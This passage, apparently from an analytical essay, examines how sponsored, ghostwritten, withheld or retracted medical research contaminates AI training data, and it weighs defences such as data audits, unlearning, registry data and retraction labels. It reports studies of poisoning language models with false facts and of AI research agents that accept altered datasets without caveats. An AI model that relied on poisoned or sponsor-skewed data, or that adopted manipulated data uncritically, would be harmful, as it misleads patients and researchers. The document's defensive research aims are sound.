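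A graph can also inherit errors from the literature. If dozens of reviews say that hormone therapy protects the heart, a graph that software builds from medical papers will probably contain that link. If it does, the screen will approve any answer that repeats the claim. Yang and colleagues found that larger and more varied graphs were harder to distort with a false abstract, and that a graph built from peer-reviewed papers was harder to distort than one of the same size built from preprints. But Wyeth's reviews were numerous and peer-reviewed. Even obvious forgeries can be hard to keep out. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for their fake papers, it missed 78.2% of them.

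Experts could compile a graph from regulators' decisions instead, which would avoid some of these errors. Checking answers against it would still miss most of what sponsors do, because a link records that a drug treats a disease but not how well. The antidepressants in Turner's 2008 study treat depression, so an answer that overstated their benefit by a third would match the graph. A sentence saying that a risk "remains controversial" might contain no claim the software could check.

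### Auditing where data came from

Gyevnár and colleagues tested two defences for AI research agents, which had accepted altered datasets without caveats in about half of runs. One was an instruction to behave like an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The other added an audit with five tasks:

1. Look for credible papers that cite the dataset.
2. Check downloads, stars and other signs that people use it.
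3. Run simple statistics to find anomalies.
4. Compare it with other datasets on the topic.
5. Consider whether someone has manipulated it.

| Share of runs in which | No defence | Scientist instruction | Instruction and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False results reached the statistics or conclusions | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
| The agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

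With the scientist instruction alone, 16.67% of runs still ended in a false finding with no caveat. The audit reduced that to zero and wrongly advised against a genuine dataset in only three cases (2%). But agents still used the altered data in 40% of runs, so the defence often depended on their noticing a problem later or adding a caveat.

The audit would be much less useful against a drug sponsor. The best predictor of an agent rating a dataset as high-risk was inconsistency with other datasets, followed by statistical anomalies. A sponsor's published trials are usually real, and if the unfavourable trials are missing, the published ones will agree with each other, as vilazodone's did. A check for citations could even favour a ghostwritten article if it were as heavily cited as the glyphosate review.

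An agent might do better if it compared published trials with a registry or the FDA's reviews, but Gyevnár and colleagues did not test this. They note that analyses by AI agents have no equivalent of trial registration. Their audit protects agents that look up data, and a developer would have to adapt it to screen a training corpus.

### Removing a claim after training

A developer could try to make a model forget a claim it learned from a bad article. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested several methods. One of its collections contained 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted. The researchers wrote two sets of questions about the same claims and trained a model to stop giving the learned answers to one set. If the model had really forgotten the claims, it should have stopped giving the learned answers to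 the other set too.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the retracted claims, before and after training with two of the methods. The last column is the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model and method | Questions used to forget | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
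| Llama, gradient difference | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

Gradient difference mostly taught the models not to answer the particular questions. In Llama, negative preference optimisation did affect answers to the other questions, but the MMLU score also fell by almost 14 points, so the model may have become worse at answering questions in general. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress the wording of a claim and leave the underlying knowledge intact.

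Retraining a poisoned model on the truth can correct its direct answers but leave it wrong when it has to use the same facts in another task. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught a model false capital cities and then retrained it on the real ones. The retrained model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. They also tested it in a game where it answered yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule used the answers to pick the capital from eight cards. Its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing, while models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

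The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, with game accuracy at 82.7% after correction. This setup is closer to the medical literature, which contains independent articles as well as sponsored ones. The correction experiments used one model and a few runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but they suggest that developers shouldn't rely on asking the model a direct question to check whether a correction has worked.

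All of this requires the developer to know which claim is wrong. If a review called the evidence on breast cancer "inconsistent", it would be hard to specify what the model should forget. If a trial was withheld, the developer would have to add the missing result.

### Remedies from medicine

Medicine has rules and records meant to expose hidden sponsors and missing trials. They cover different parts of the problem.

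| Remedy | Ghostwritten review | Withheld trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration and results reporting | No | Yes, if the rules cover the trial and the sponsor obeys |
| Authorship and disclosure rules | Yes, if the authors tell the truth | No |
| Payment databases | Only if the company paid the named author | No |
| Retraction notices | Yes, but often many years later | No, because there is no article to retract |
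| Archives of litigation documents | Yes, if somebody sues | Yes, if somebody sues |

Registration and results reporting are the defences best supported by evidence. Journals reported the failed trials of newer antidepressants more openly than those of older ones, which Turner and colleagues attribute partly to new rules. An American law of 2007 requires certain trials to report their results. In practice it took effect for trials due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that tracks compliance because the FDA doesn't do so publicly. The FDA does sometimes send noncompliance letters, most recently in October to Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

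When the FDA approves a drug, it often asks the company for further studies. Recent evidence on compliance is mixed. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research in *JAMA Network Open* that found companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and had made most of the results public. But Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of follow-up studies are behind schedule. These findings are compatible because a company can finish a study years late. Neither figure covers trials that companies run for their own purposes, such as Parke-Davis's trials of gabapentin for off-label uses.

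Regulators' documents can also reveal unfavourable results. The FDA had begun publishing the letters in which it declines to approve a drug, but it seems to have paused publication, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

Where a public registry holds unpublished results, a developer could add them to the training data, but they might need extra weight. In the earlier example of ten trials, the company published four and ten other articles cited each one, which makes 44 favourable documents. Adding one registry report for each of the six missing trials would add only six documents. The developer would have to include each report eleven times to match the number of documents about each published trial. It is also unclear whether a model would learn as much from a table of results as from an article's conclusions.

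Authorship rules depend on honesty. *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, said that despite the rules there was no evidence ghostwriting had abated. It discusses a proposal by the medical writer Alastair Matheson to list writers and companies as authors and to give as much weight to who originated an article as to who wrote it. This would help with training data too, because a byline usually stays with an abstract, while an acknowledgement at the end of an article often doesn't.

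Payment databases, such as the American government's Open Payments, list what companies pay doctors. They could reveal fees like those for signing gabapentin articles, but might have missed Wyeth's authors, who apparently weren't paid for their part. A payment also doesn't prove that someone else wrote the article.

Retraction notices often fail to reach training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, the collection of academic papers in the open training corpus Dolma, for papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. peS2o contained about 12,200 of them, including almost half of the retracted papers in health and biology. For 79%, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. In a separate random sample of retracted papers, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. Gracia relied on an AI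 model for most of the checking and co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of measurement, but published the data so that others can verify it.

The litigation archives contain the strongest evidence of ghostwriting, and a developer could search them for the titles of articles in a corpus. But the archives are incomplete and grow slowly, and someone has to read the documents and act on them, which took eight years with the Monsanto emails.

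### Attaching records to training documents

Medicine's records of corrections and retractions would be more useful if they were part of the training data. Gracia proposes giving each document a field that points to any correction or retraction, so that developers can remove, replace or label the document. This information already exists in a form that software can read. OpenAlex, a free index of research, had flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample.

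Gracia tested labels only in prompts, where they worked well. Gracia gave five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages from EU law and asked them to choose the one that applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53.4% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time.

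Vaguer warnings have much less effect. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested a "low reliability" label on search results. The agents' instructions told them to consider the label, but it reduced how often they adopted the results only from 81.9% to 78.0%. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards an answer even when the prompt said its source was right 0% of the time. A retraction label is more like Gracia's labels, because it identifies a document that is no longer valid. A funding label is closer to a reliability warning, because it gives a reason for doubt without supplying a better answer.

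Labelling training data by source has been tested less thoroughly. Models normally train on documents with no record of their source, and *The SMeL Test* (2025) suggests that they therefore have to tell sources apart mostly by style. Style would be little help in identifying a ghostwritten review, which a professional has written to look like any other. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes an experiment that put each document's web address at the start of its text. The models learned more efficiently, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could later steer their answers.

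The addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A journal's address would group a ghostwritten review with the journal's legitimate articles, but a sponsor's name might group Wyeth's 26 papers from 18 journals. The experiment did not include funding, registration or retraction records, so their use in pretraining remains a proposal.

Developers can also prepare for an article to be exposed as ghostwritten. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, covers methods that insert fingerprints or metadata into a corpus before training so that people can trace a model's output back to its sources. If these methods worked for journal articles, then once a court released emails showing that a review was ghostwritten, a developer could check which answers depended on it. The methods would not detect the ghostwriting itself.

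### The cost of discounting sponsored research

A developer could go further and give sponsored articles less weight than independent ones. If a subject has *n* sponsored articles and *m* independent ones, and each sponsored article has weight *w*, the sponsor's share of the subject is

*wn* / (*wn* + *m*)

With 50 sponsored and 100 independent articles, the sponsored share is 33% if sponsored articles get full weight, 20% at half weight and about 5% at one-tenth. Giving them less weight could reduce the sponsor's influence if share matters as much as it seems to, but none of the studies described here has tried it.

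Ignoring company trials would also discard much sound evidence. Companies submitted all the antidepressant trials in Turner's 2008 study, and every drug still beat placebo when the unpublished trials were included. A model that ignored company trials would lose much of the evidence that these drugs work.

Discounting papers by declared funding would also penalise the wrong companies. Half of the rofecoxib reviews disclosed neither Merck's sponsorship nor a payment to the author, and these would have kept their full weight, so a company could gain by hiding its role. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) objects more broadly that ratings of a source's reliability are open to dispute and should not decide whether a claim is true.

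Judging each study by its methods would be better, but models can't yet do this reliably. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested 24 models and found that, unlike human experts, they did not become more sceptical when studies had design flaws. Newer models may do better, but even a model that judged methods perfectly could assess only the studies it had access to.

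The manufacturer of a new drug may have run every trial and commissioned every review. With no independent papers, *m* is zero, and the sponsor's share stays at 100% for any weight above zero, while a weight of zero means the model learns nothing about the drug.
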